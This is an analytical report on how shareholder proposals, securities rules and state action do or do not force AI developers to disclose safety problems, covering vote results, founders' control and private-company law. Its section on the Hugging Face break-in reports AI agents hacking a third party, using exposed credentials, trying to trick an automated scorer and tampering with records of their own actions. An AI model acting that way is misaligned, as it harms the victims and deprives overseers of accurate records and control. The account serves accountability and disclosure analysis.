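Meta's board recommended a vote against the proposal, according to Boardroom Alpha. Alphabet's board, facing the same request, replied that its frameworks for governing AI and data already provide comprehensive oversight. Meta had made a similar argument against the misinformation proposal in 2024, pointing to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and calling the requested report "unnecessary" (Fortune, 2024). Replies like these describe a company's policies to investors but give little evidence of whether the policies work.

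The proposal won 10.2% of the vote at Meta in May 2026. After adjusting for the founders' extra votes, Glass Lewis found that the proposal had more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta that year. It probably appealed to investors partly because a copyright lawsuit is a familiar financial risk, which they can take seriously without sharing the sponsor's conservative politics or having a view on AI. A safety proposal might therefore do better if it explained what a failed safeguard could cost the company.

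### Alphabet and its audit committee

At Alphabet, the Canadian shareholder group SHARE asked the board to add oversight of AI to its audit committee's charter. The board replied that its directors already had technical expertise and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The new committee met once that year, while the audit committee, which had existed throughout 2025, met thirteen times.

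The proposal received only 3.7% of the votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors do not want to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some investors may also have worried that audit committees already have too much to do. In June 2026, shareholders of the Canadian software company Shopify rejected a proposal on responsible AI that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

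The proposal at Alphabet would not have required the company to publish anything. It could have helped disclosure indirectly, because a committee with a written duty to oversee AI would have a reason to ask the safety staff for their findings. But Alphabet's new committee could do the same, and shareholders had little evidence that the audit committee would do it better.

### How much the founders' votes matter

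The reported percentages understate outside support at Meta and Alphabet, where each of the founders' special shares carries ten votes. According to Glass Lewis, founders controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet at the time of the 2026 meetings, while owning less than 20% of either company's economic value.

If insiders oppose a proposal, a simple formula estimates its support among everyone else:

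outside support = reported support ÷ share of votes that insiders do not hold

For the proposal on training data in 2026, it gives:

Meta: 10.2% ÷ (100% − 60.8%) = 10.2% ÷ 39.2% ≈ 26%

Alphabet: 12.2% ÷ (100% − 52.9%) = 12.2% ÷ 47.1% ≈ 26%

About a quarter of outside investors therefore supported the request at each company, roughly twice the 13.4% support reported at Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft's figure needs no such correction because every share has one vote.

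The formula assumes that everyone votes, but some outside shareholders do not, so the founders' share of the votes cast is larger than their share of all votes. Alphabet's shares carried 14.18 billion votes, but shareholders cast only 12.37 billion on the proposals. The founders' 52.9% comes to about 7.5 billion votes, which is 61% of the votes cast. Correcting for this raises the estimate of outside support for the data proposal from 26% to about 31%.

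*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* goes further and removes all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, on the assumption that every holder voted with the board. The table compares that estimate with the simple formula.

| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Reported support | Simple formula | Without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights for all shares | 31.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 26% | 38% |
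| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 20% | 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 8% | 12% |

The last column is probably a little too high, because a few Class B holders are neither directors nor executives and may have voted differently or not at all. Nobody outside Alphabet can check, because the company does not publish results by class. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal asking Meta to publish its results by class from 2027. According to Glass Lewis, the proposal won close to a majority, presumably of the outside votes.

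By either method, most outside investors at Alphabet voted against all three AI proposals. The founders' votes widened the defeats, but the proposals would have failed without them. The proposal for equal voting rights, however, would have passed easily if each share had carried one vote. The closest example of a winning AI-related proposal comes from Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments. One of the Catholic sponsors at Microsoft says 56% of Palantir's non-insider investors supported a proposal for a human rights assessment.

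The founders' votes may also keep the data proposal off the next ballots. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return in 2027, but this appears to be a mistake. A proposal needs 15% of the vote on its second attempt to return, and this one won 12.3% and then 12.2%. Meta could exclude it for the same reason. If all shareholders vote, the proposal needs 32% of outside votes at Alphabet and 38% at Meta to reach 15%.

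### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's founders have a similar degree of control through a single share, an arrangement described on the cover of the company's S-1. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally but no right to dividends or other payments. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Most holders of Class N shares are business partners with almost no voting rights.

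A shareholder proposal at Anthropic can therefore win at most 49.9% if the founders oppose it. Suppose that it has the same outside support as the data proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and that everyone votes:

26% × 49.9% ≈ 13%

That would be enough to resubmit the proposal after a first vote but not after a second. To reach the 25% needed on a third attempt, it would need just over half of the other votes.

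The arrangement is also more durable than Meta's or Alphabet's in one respect. The Class F share always carries 50.1%, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells, whereas founders with ten-vote shares lose influence if they sell many of them or if the company issues many new voting shares.

Anthropic has a second unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees are meant to be independent, with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold another special class of shares, Class T, which generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no vote on shareholder proposals.

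Anthropic's trustees may have more influence than a shareholder vote would, because they can replace directors who ignore a reasonable request, while a shareholder proposal is usually only advisory. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A board chosen under these rules might be unusually willing to publish a safety report. But if the founders and the trustees both preferred to keep a finding private, outside shareholders could not outvote them.

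The founders could vote for a proposal, but because they run the company, they could also publish the information without one. A proposal would be most useful when they were reluctant to publish, and in that case their 50.1% of the vote would defeat it.

### How large fund managers voted

The biggest outside investors in these companies are fund managers who hold shares for millions of savers. A company's vote totals do not show how each manager voted, but Alphabet's totals rule out some possibilities.

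BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, had 2.5% of the votes, or about 355 million. It cannot have cast all of them for the proposal on water use and AI, which received only 185 million votes in favour. It could have cast them all for the audit committee proposal, which received 461 million, but then all other shareholders, including the sponsor, would have supplied only about 106 million.

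The proposal for equal voting rights won an estimated 96% of the votes outside Class B, so nearly every large investor must have supported it. The same shareholders gave the AI proposals between 5% and 38% of their votes. The managers were therefore not simply deferring to the board. They seem much more willing to challenge the founders over their own rights as shareholders than to ask for another report on AI.

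### Why support has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. But average support for shareholder proposals across all subjects and companies rose to 27.9% in 2026, while the number of proposals fell (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

The latest fall in average support came more from a change in what shareholders proposed than from a change in how they viewed the same proposals. Proposals resubmitted in 2026 won about as much support as before. Support for the data request rose by 0.3 percentage points at Meta and fell by 0.1 at Alphabet. At Amazon, support for a request about data centres and greenhouse gas emissions fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. A group of less popular requests pulled the average down, including one for a workers' advisory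 council on AI at Amazon that won 0.001%.

Alphabet's four explicitly AI-related proposals show the effect:

(12.2% + 9.3% + 3.7% + 1.5%) ÷ 4 ≈ 6.7%

Without the water and audit committee proposals, the average would have been 10.8%.

The earlier drop, from 2024 to 2025, is harder to explain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted at the time that the first AI proposals received unusually high support for new requests. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on its use of AI, one of the proposals that SEC staff had refused to let companies exclude. Few companies had published much about their AI policies by then, so a request for basic information was easy to support.

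Boards can now answer AI proposals more persuasively by citing what their companies have already published. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the misinformation proposal received 21% of votes. Open MIC and its partners filed the proposal again because the report did not assess the risks they had asked about, but an investor with hundreds of ballots to review might still have considered the report sufficient. A safety proposal at Google would face the same difficulty because the company can point to its model cards.

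### What the proxy advisers recommended

Many institutional investors consult the two main proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, before voting. The advisers disagreed about the human rights proposal at Microsoft in 2025. On 25 November, according to the ADL, Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. Five days later ISS supported it, which GeekWire called a rare endorsement for a first-time filing.

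In 2026 both advisers opposed two human rights proposals at Microsoft that the Anti-Defamation League describes as related to Israel, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service on 5 December. One of these proposals is almost certainly the one ISS supported a year earlier. Its main request has hardly changed, but Microsoft has since added to its review procedures and published the summary of its second review, which may have persuaded ISS that another report was unnecessary.

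The vote on 8 December should give some idea of how much the advice matters. If support drops well below 2025's 26.3%, the loss of ISS's backing will be an obvious explanation, though Microsoft's own changes could account for some of the fall. If support holds steady, investors were probably deciding independently.

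## What a proposal can achieve without winning

Even if a shareholder proposal loses the vote or never reaches one, it can lead a company to disclose information. Sponsors often expect to lose and file mainly to bring a subject to managers' attention, as Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan explain in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (2021). AI proposals have led to some disclosures without winning, but most of these disclosures describe policies, and companies would probably have published some of this information anyway.

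### Withdrawals in return for a promise

A company that wants to avoid a vote can offer shareholders part of what they asked for, and they can then withdraw the proposal. In June 2021, shareholders asked Microsoft to evaluate how well it followed its human rights policies. That October, Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review of some of its business with governments and police (Bass, 2021, *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government*). The shareholders withdrew their proposal before the annual meeting.

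The review resulted in Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023). The law firm interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven Microsoft executives, about the services Microsoft licenses to US police and immigration agencies. It found no evidence that Microsoft itself caused human rights abuses. In most cases, Microsoft only supplied a platform on which others built software. But Microsoft had helped develop some products, including one for the New York police, and Foley Hoag concluded that the company had at least a responsibility to reduce any harm from them. The firm also found that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow formal procedures for identifying human rights risks.

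Without the proposal, Microsoft probably would not have published these findings about how it worked. It had commissioned similar assessments before, including one on AI in 2018, and some employees also objected to its government contracts. But Foley Hoag gives the proposal as the reason for this assessment, and GeekWire reported at the time that similar requests to Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Alphabet had not succeeded.

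The sponsors got a narrower review than they wanted. They had also asked about military customers, but Microsoft excluded those customers because it thought including them would make the assessment too broad. Foley Hoag did not examine individual contracts either. The report appeared in June 2023, although Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment* had announced it for 2022.

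Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft consider a separate assessment of its military business. In autumn 2025, supporters of a new proposal complained in *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* that the company had never publicly confirmed doing one. By then, journalists had revealed that the Israeli military was storing surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. The 2021 sponsors' examples came from the US military, so a wider assessment might also have missed this. Still, an AI developer could bargain in the same way, for instance by accepting a review of bias in its chatbot on the condition that the reviewers leave out its models' hacking abilities.

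Later AI deals have been less informative. In 2024 SHARE withdrew a proposal at UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, after the company promised to report on its ethical guidelines, limits and complaints procedures for AI. PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* records the same terms, which did not require the company to disclose how often its AI had made mistakes. UnitedHealth had already put a one-page AI policy in its 2022 sustainability report, according to Innovation Leader's *UnitedHealth Group Responsible AI Policy* (2024), so it would probably have published some of this material anyway. The company's website now lists principles for its AI, including that it should perform reliably.

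The AFL-CIO's funds withdrew similar proposals that year at Disney and at the cable company Comcast, and SHARE expected both companies to publish reports. A company has more reason to negotiate when it has failed to keep a proposal off the ballot, as Disney had, so abolishing Rule 14a-8 would probably lead to fewer deals as well as fewer votes.

### Reports published after a vote

The AFL-CIO funds' request for a report on Apple's use of AI received 37.5% of the vote in February 2024. At the meeting, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, promised to disclose more later that year about the company's plans for generative AI, according to Rathbones, an investment manager that supported the proposal. SHARE attributes this promise to the vote.

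Cook may well have been responding to the vote, since most shareholders vote before a meeting. But Apple was preparing to launch AI features for its phones and computers, which it presented in June, and it would have had to explain its plans for them anyway. The sponsors also had not asked about product plans.

Microsoft published more after its shareholders voted on the human rights proposal in December 2025, but the order of events matters:

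- On 1 July 2025, shareholders filed the proposal.
- On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
- On 15 August, Microsoft announced a review of the allegations.
- On 25 September, Microsoft told its staff that it had disabled some of the services the Israeli defence ministry was using.
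- In December, about 26% of votes supported the proposal.
- In June 2026, Microsoft published a final summary of the review.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the law firm Covington & Burling found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including information about the ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. But Microsoft had already announced this in September, and it states in the summary that the factual findings have not changed since, so the vote cannot have produced them.

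The new material in the summary is mostly about procedures. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported on 5 June that Microsoft had promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts. Microsoft also promised clearer guidance for employees and regular reviews of its acceptable use policies. The vote may have encouraged these changes, but shareholders were not the only people asking for them. Microsoft also mentions concerns from employees and the public, and in Access Now's *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, campaign groups called for the full review.

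### What boards write in reply

A board's printed reasons for opposing a proposal can contain new information. SHARE's 2026 proposal on Alphabet's audit committee won only 3.7% of the vote but drew a useful reply from the board.

Alphabet reorganised its board committees in October 2025 and removed a reference to civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter. In its reply to the proposal, the board explained that the full board oversees AI together with three committees: audit, risk and compliance, and compensation. According to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), Alphabet had not made this clear since the reorganisation. SHARE was not satisfied, because the charters still did not mention AI. It pointed out that Microsoft and Meta had written AI oversight into theirs.

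In its reply, Alphabet told investors who is responsible for AI but not what those people have learned about its dangers. It probably would not have published even this much in spring 2026 without the proposal. If a serious safety failure came to light and none of the three committees had ever discussed AI, investors could also use the reply in court to argue that the board had misled them about a specific fact, and Alphabet could not easily dismiss its statement as puffery.

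### Letters to other shareholders

Shareholders can urge each other to vote a certain way without asking for anyone's proxy. If they do this in writing and own more than $5 million of the shares concerned, they must send the SEC a copy within three days, under a cover sheet called a notice of exempt solicitation. The SEC introduced this requirement in 1992 so that large shareholders could not campaign in secret. Smaller shareholders later began to file notices voluntarily.

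On 23 January 2026, SEC staff began objecting to notices from shareholders below the threshold. According to the SEC's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*, these shareholders were filing the vast majority of notices, apparently for publicity. McRitchie's *Exempt Solicitations Move From Push to Pull* reports that hundreds of sponsors lost access to EDGAR as a result, and describes a free website that publishes their letters instead. The investor with $30,000 of Anthropic shares in the earlier example could not file a notice to support her own proposal. The SEC's September 2026 plan would end the notices for large shareholders too.

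For now, large shareholders still file notices of exempt solicitation. In May 2026 Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, used its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) to support a request that Alphabet report on gaps in its oversight of customer and user data. Investor Advocates for Social Justice had to file its October letter about Microsoft because the proposal's sponsors together own more than $5 million of Microsoft's shares.

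These letters contain what outsiders have pieced together, not new disclosures from the company. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, which supporters of the 2025 proposal filed before the vote, cites Microsoft's May 2025 announcement that a first review had found no evidence its technology had harmed people. The journalists who reported in August on the roughly 200 million hours of stored phone calls relied partly on internal Microsoft documents, which the supporters argue the first review cannot have examined. Both the announcement and the reporting were already public, but investors who had read only the announcement would not have known that anyone had reason to doubt it.

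Shareholders could use the same method on AI safety by comparing a developer's published test results with the vague warnings in its 10-K. They could not do this with unpublished results. They are also liable for false statements in a notice, so they would have to be careful about accusing a developer of hiding something.

### What happened with climate risks

Flammer and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether proposals make companies disclose more. They studied 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016, all of which had received social or environmental proposals. Each year, the nonprofit CDP sent companies a questionnaire about their climate risks, and the researchers counted how many of three kinds of risk each company reported: new regulation, physical damage from events such as floods, and other risks such as reputational harm. They then tested whether a company reported more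 kinds of risk in the year after it received an environmental proposal, allowing for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

Each proposal was followed by an average increase of 0.101 kinds of risk, or about one more for every ten proposals. Since companies reported 2.2 kinds on average, the relative increase was:

0.101 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 4.6%

A company that was already becoming more open might also have attracted more proposals. The researchers therefore looked at "waves", in which one shareholder sent the same proposal to at least five companies and so was less likely to have picked any of them for its openness. This gave a larger but less precise estimate of 0.350, or about 16%.

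The effect depended on who filed the proposal. An estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error before researchers can be fairly confident that the true effect is not zero.

| Sponsor | Extra kinds of risk reported per proposal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All sponsors | 0.101 | 0.043 |
| Institutional investors | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Long-term institutional investors | 0.151 | 0.065 |
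| Short-term institutional investors | −0.011 | 0.129 |
| Individuals, unions, religious groups and others | 0.062 | 0.075 |

The study therefore found no clear effect for proposals from individuals, unions and religious groups. It does not prove that these proposals are less effective than those from institutions, because the difference could be due to chance.

The outcome measure is also crude, because a company that mentioned floods in one sentence counted the same as one that estimated its losses from them. The study shows that companies disclosed more kinds of risk, but not that they revealed anything they had been hiding.

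Other research is more pessimistic. In 2007 the management scholars Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman reported that companies' social performance got worse after shareholders filed proposals on social issues, even when the company had settled with the sponsor. They suggested that managers settle to appear cooperative while resisting real change. Their study measured conduct rather than disclosure, so it does not contradict the climate result, but it is a reason to be cautious about counting withdrawn proposals as successes.

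### How far this applies to AI safety

The climate sponsors had the advantage of a standard questionnaire. CDP asked companies how likely each risk was, how much it might cost and what they were doing about it, so investors could compare the answers. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and decide how to describe the results. That makes it easier to satisfy a proposal with a statement of principles, as UnitedHealth's agreement allowed. Flammer has since written that, even for climate risks, mandatory disclosure would probably do more than shareholder activism to improve the quality and uniformity of what companies publish.

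AI proposals partly meet the condition of having large investors' support. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Legal & General, both among Apple's ten largest shareholders, voted for the 2024 proposal at Apple, according to Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. Both have also published what they expect of companies' AI oversight, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* notes. But the Apple proposal requested only basic information about policies. Nobody knows whether these investors would back a request for a developer's dangerous test results, which could help competitors or lower the value of the investors' own shares. They had less to fear from the disclosure of climate risks. Flammer and colleagues examined 248 such disclosures that followed shareholder activism and found that share prices rose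 about 1% more than expected in the 21 trading days around them.

AI proposals also come from a mixture of sponsors. The climate study counts socially responsible funds as long-term institutions, so Arjuna Capital would belong to the group with the clearest effect, but the AFL-CIO and the Catholic order that filed at Microsoft would not. Founders can defeat almost any proposal at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, so a large minority vote threatens managers there less than at a company where next year's proposal might pass.

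One explanation for the climate result may still apply to AI developers. Flammer and colleagues suggest that proposals make managers aware of risks they had neglected, prompting them to order an assessment. An AI developer's safety staff may already have assessed the risks without the executives who sign its filings ever seeing the results. If shareholders used a proposal to ask how test results reach the board, that could prompt those executives to look at the results themselves. Shareholders would not see the results, but executives who had seen them could no longer plead ignorance if they signed a misleading 10-K.

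## What the law requires of OpenAI and other private developers

OpenAI does not have to publish an annual report or print shareholder proposals, although investors had valued it at $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It must still give some information to people who buy its shares or receive them as pay, but it can usually require them to keep it confidential.

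### How a company this large stays private

The 1933 Act exempts share sales that do not involve a public offering. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court limited this exemption to sales to people who can "fend for themselves" without a registration statement. Most companies now rely on SEC Rule 506(b), which lets them raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, and from up to 35 others who understand the risks, as long as they do not advertise the shares. The company files a short public notice, Form D, that gives the amount and names its executives and directors. The form has no risk factors, and if every buyer is accredited, the rule does not require the company to give them any specific information.

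A company that raises money this way can still become subject to public reporting under Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act if it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited. The count applies on the last day of the company's financial year, and a company over the limit has 120 days to register, as Securities Law Blog (2021) explains. OpenAI passed the asset threshold long ago, so whether it must register depends on its number of holders.

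Two rules keep that number low. The first excludes employees who received their shares as pay. Congress ordered this exclusion in the JOBS Act of 2012, and the SEC added it to its definition of "held of record" in 2016. The second counts a fund, partnership or company on the share register as one holder, however many people have invested in it.

Suppose a developer has these owners:

| Owners | People or firms with an economic interest | Holders of record |
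|---|---|---|
| 150 investment vehicles with 90 investors each | 13,500 | 150 |
| Employees who received shares as pay | 5,000 | 0 |
| Accredited investors who bought shares directly | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 18,900 | 550 |

If all the vehicles are accredited too, the developer could add another 1,449 accredited holders and still not have to report. The SEC can count a vehicle's investors individually if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the vehicle's main purpose is to get around the limit. That is hard to show when the vehicle also has an ordinary commercial purpose, such as pooling small investments.

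Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, including employees with shares. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that this rule had hastened their decision to go public, and Facebook was approaching the same limit before its 2012 offering. The developer in the example would have exceeded it even without counting employees. By changing the rule in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded, Congress removed the main legal pressure on large technology companies to start reporting.

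### Fraud rules in private sales

Rule 10b-5 covers OpenAI whenever it sells shares to investors or buys them back from staff. The best-known private company to break the rule is probably Theranos, which raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its blood-testing machines could do. The SEC charged it in 2018, more than two years after a newspaper exposed the problem. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors its safeguards worked when its own tests showed they did not.

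Investors in private companies have more to prove than those who buy on an exchange. The presumption from *Basic*, that buyers rely on public statements reflected in the market price, applies only in an efficient market, and private shares do not trade in one. Each investor therefore has to show that they relied on the false statement. But a large investor, unlike a member of the public buying Microsoft shares, can ask for test results before it pays. Such investors normally sign confidentiality agreements, so a private developer could fully disclose a safety problem to them without anyone else learning of it.

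The rule also protects sellers. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, an organised purchase of shares from existing holders, when it announced its draft S-1 in June 2026. If a company buys shares from its staff while hiding news that would raise the price, the staff can have a claim. Such news could include a dangerous capability that also made a model more valuable. Employees who sell shares may therefore have a stronger legal claim to be told about such a capability than outside investors who buy shares.

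The SEC has investigated OpenAI under these rules at least once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors, then reinstated him less than two weeks later. The SEC subpoenaed the company that December and examined Altman's internal communications to find out whether investors had been misled, according to Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). Some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's accusation, and one said the SEC had not identified any particular statement as misleading, according to a summary by ABI, a bankruptcy institute.

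Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome of the inquiry. The inquiry gave officials access to documents about a dispute over candour at OpenAI, but the public has learned almost nothing from it.

### What employees and shareholders can see

Companies that pay staff in shares usually rely on another exemption, Rule 701. If a private company issues more than $10 million of securities under the rule in 12 months, it must give the recipients financial statements and information about the investment's risks. In 2018 the personal finance company Credit Karma paid a $160,000 penalty for withholding this information from employees who received stock options.

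Rule 701 could require a developer to describe a serious safety problem to thousands of employees, many of whom would understand it better than an investor would. But the rule does not specify how detailed the description must be, and the company can put the document on a password-protected site and forbid staff to share it. The company may also issue some of the shares under a different exemption.

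OpenAI is a Delaware company, so its shareholders can also ask to inspect its records under Section 220 of the state's corporate law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, and some credible evidence that there is something to investigate. The records can support a lawsuit against directors. In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell, a private ice cream maker, killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which recorded no regular discussion of food safety, although managers had received test results showing listeria in the company's plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let him sue the directors for failing to oversee the company's most important risk.

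A shareholder who suspected that OpenAI's board never discussed test results for the company's models could try the same approach. In 2025, though, Delaware limited inspections mostly to formal documents, including board minutes and the material directors received. The shareholder usually couldn't obtain results that stayed with the safety staff. A person who invested through a pooled vehicle generally has no inspection right, because the vehicle is the shareholder. Private companies often ask employees to give up the right when they accept shares.

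OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so it must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include facts and an assessment of the company's success. Delaware law does not require the company to publish it.

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, no company, private or listed, may use a confidentiality agreement or any other means to stop people from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with its staff had broken this rule.

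### What investors' filings reveal

Some of the largest investors in private AI developers are listed companies, so their filings might be expected to expose problems that the developers keep private. They do reveal a good deal about money. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025 and has to include its share of OpenAI's profits or losses in its own accounts. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. From this, anyone could estimate the loss at OpenAI:

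$3.1 billion ÷ 27% ≈ $11.5 billion

The estimate is rough because the $3.1 billion is after tax and Microsoft's stake was changing. But it gave the public an idea of a quarterly loss that OpenAI had not published.

No accounting rule produces a similar figure for failed safeguards. Microsoft warned about AI misuse in its 10-K for the year to June 2026 without naming any incident at OpenAI or at Microsoft itself. Amazon and Alphabet invested in Anthropic before it listed, and the best-known entries about those investments in their filings were also financial. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Earlier that year, Alphabet reported a gain of about $8 billion on an unnamed private company, which journalists identified as Anthropic.

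An investor has to disclose a developer's safety problem only if the problem is material to the investor. Suppose a control failure at OpenAI reduced its value by 10%, from $852 billion. With a 27% stake, Microsoft would lose:

27% × $85.2 billion ≈ $23 billion

Microsoft is worth more than $3 trillion, so this is less than 0.8% of its value. Its lawyers could fairly argue for leaving the failure out of its filings, even if they knew about it. That argument would be weaker if the failure also affected Microsoft's own products, many of which use OpenAI's models.

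### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. This was a known AI safety problem at a private developer, and its history shows which sources of information worked.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Source |
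|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had compromised Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 28 July | They had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 5 August | They had coordinated through an improvised message board | OpenAI staff, at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI had taken about a week to notice; roughly 700 agents had joined the attack | Reports by OpenAI and by METR with Redwood Research |
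| 16 November | OpenAI had allegedly admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times | California's lawsuit |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July. After that, OpenAI was fairly quick and open, and its updates included facts that outsiders might never have found, such as the accounts on other services.

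OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete, however. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some also tampered with records of their own actions, which is more disturbing than stealing answers for anyone worried about losing control of AI systems.

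OpenAI set limits on METR's investigation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They studied only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had started in May. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They had better access than any shareholder could have obtained, but OpenAI had invited them and could have refused. The week after OpenAI's announcement, METR had already argued that developers should routinely log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

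State officials could demand information without OpenAI's invitation. On 3 August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about the attack, and on 30 September California served a subpoena on OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the 27 are among them, more than 50 had not been disclosed publicly.

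These are allegations, and the total does not show how serious the other incidents were; some may have been brief and harmless. OpenAI said in July that its review had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack, and it responded to the lawsuit by arguing that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If other laboratories do face the same problem, that is a reason to publish the full list, since they could learn from it.

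California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give its investigators details of every incident. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), they received "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. So a subpoena produced the number but few details of the incidents. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply whether or not anyone bought shares. If the case continues, it could bring out more documents than a securities suit would, because California does not have to prove that investors lost money.

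### If OpenAI had been listed

Public-company reporting rules would probably not have made OpenAI announce the attack any sooner. The agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, so Item 1.05 of Form 8-K could have applied. If OpenAI had decided on Monday 20 July that the incident was material, its report would have been due on Friday 24 July, but it published its statement on Tuesday 21 July.

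A listing might have made a difference for the other incidents. Few of them would have been material enough for an 8-K, but a listed OpenAI would have had to describe its risks every year. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook* ruling, it would have risked liability by warning only that agents "could" escape its control after they had already done so dozens of times. It would therefore have had good reason to admit that agents had escaped, but it could have done so in one sentence, without giving the number of incidents, their dates or their causes. California's figure would still have been new information.

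A smaller private developer would probably have revealed less than OpenAI did. Hugging Face is well known, and the attack drew the attention of journalists and more than a dozen state governments. If an obscure start-up's AI agents broke into a company that preferred not to disclose it, securities law would give the public no way to find out. State AI safety laws might require the start-up to report the break-in to officials, depending on its size and the harm done.

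### The postponed offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, saying it expected the news to leak. It had not chosen a date for going public and said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

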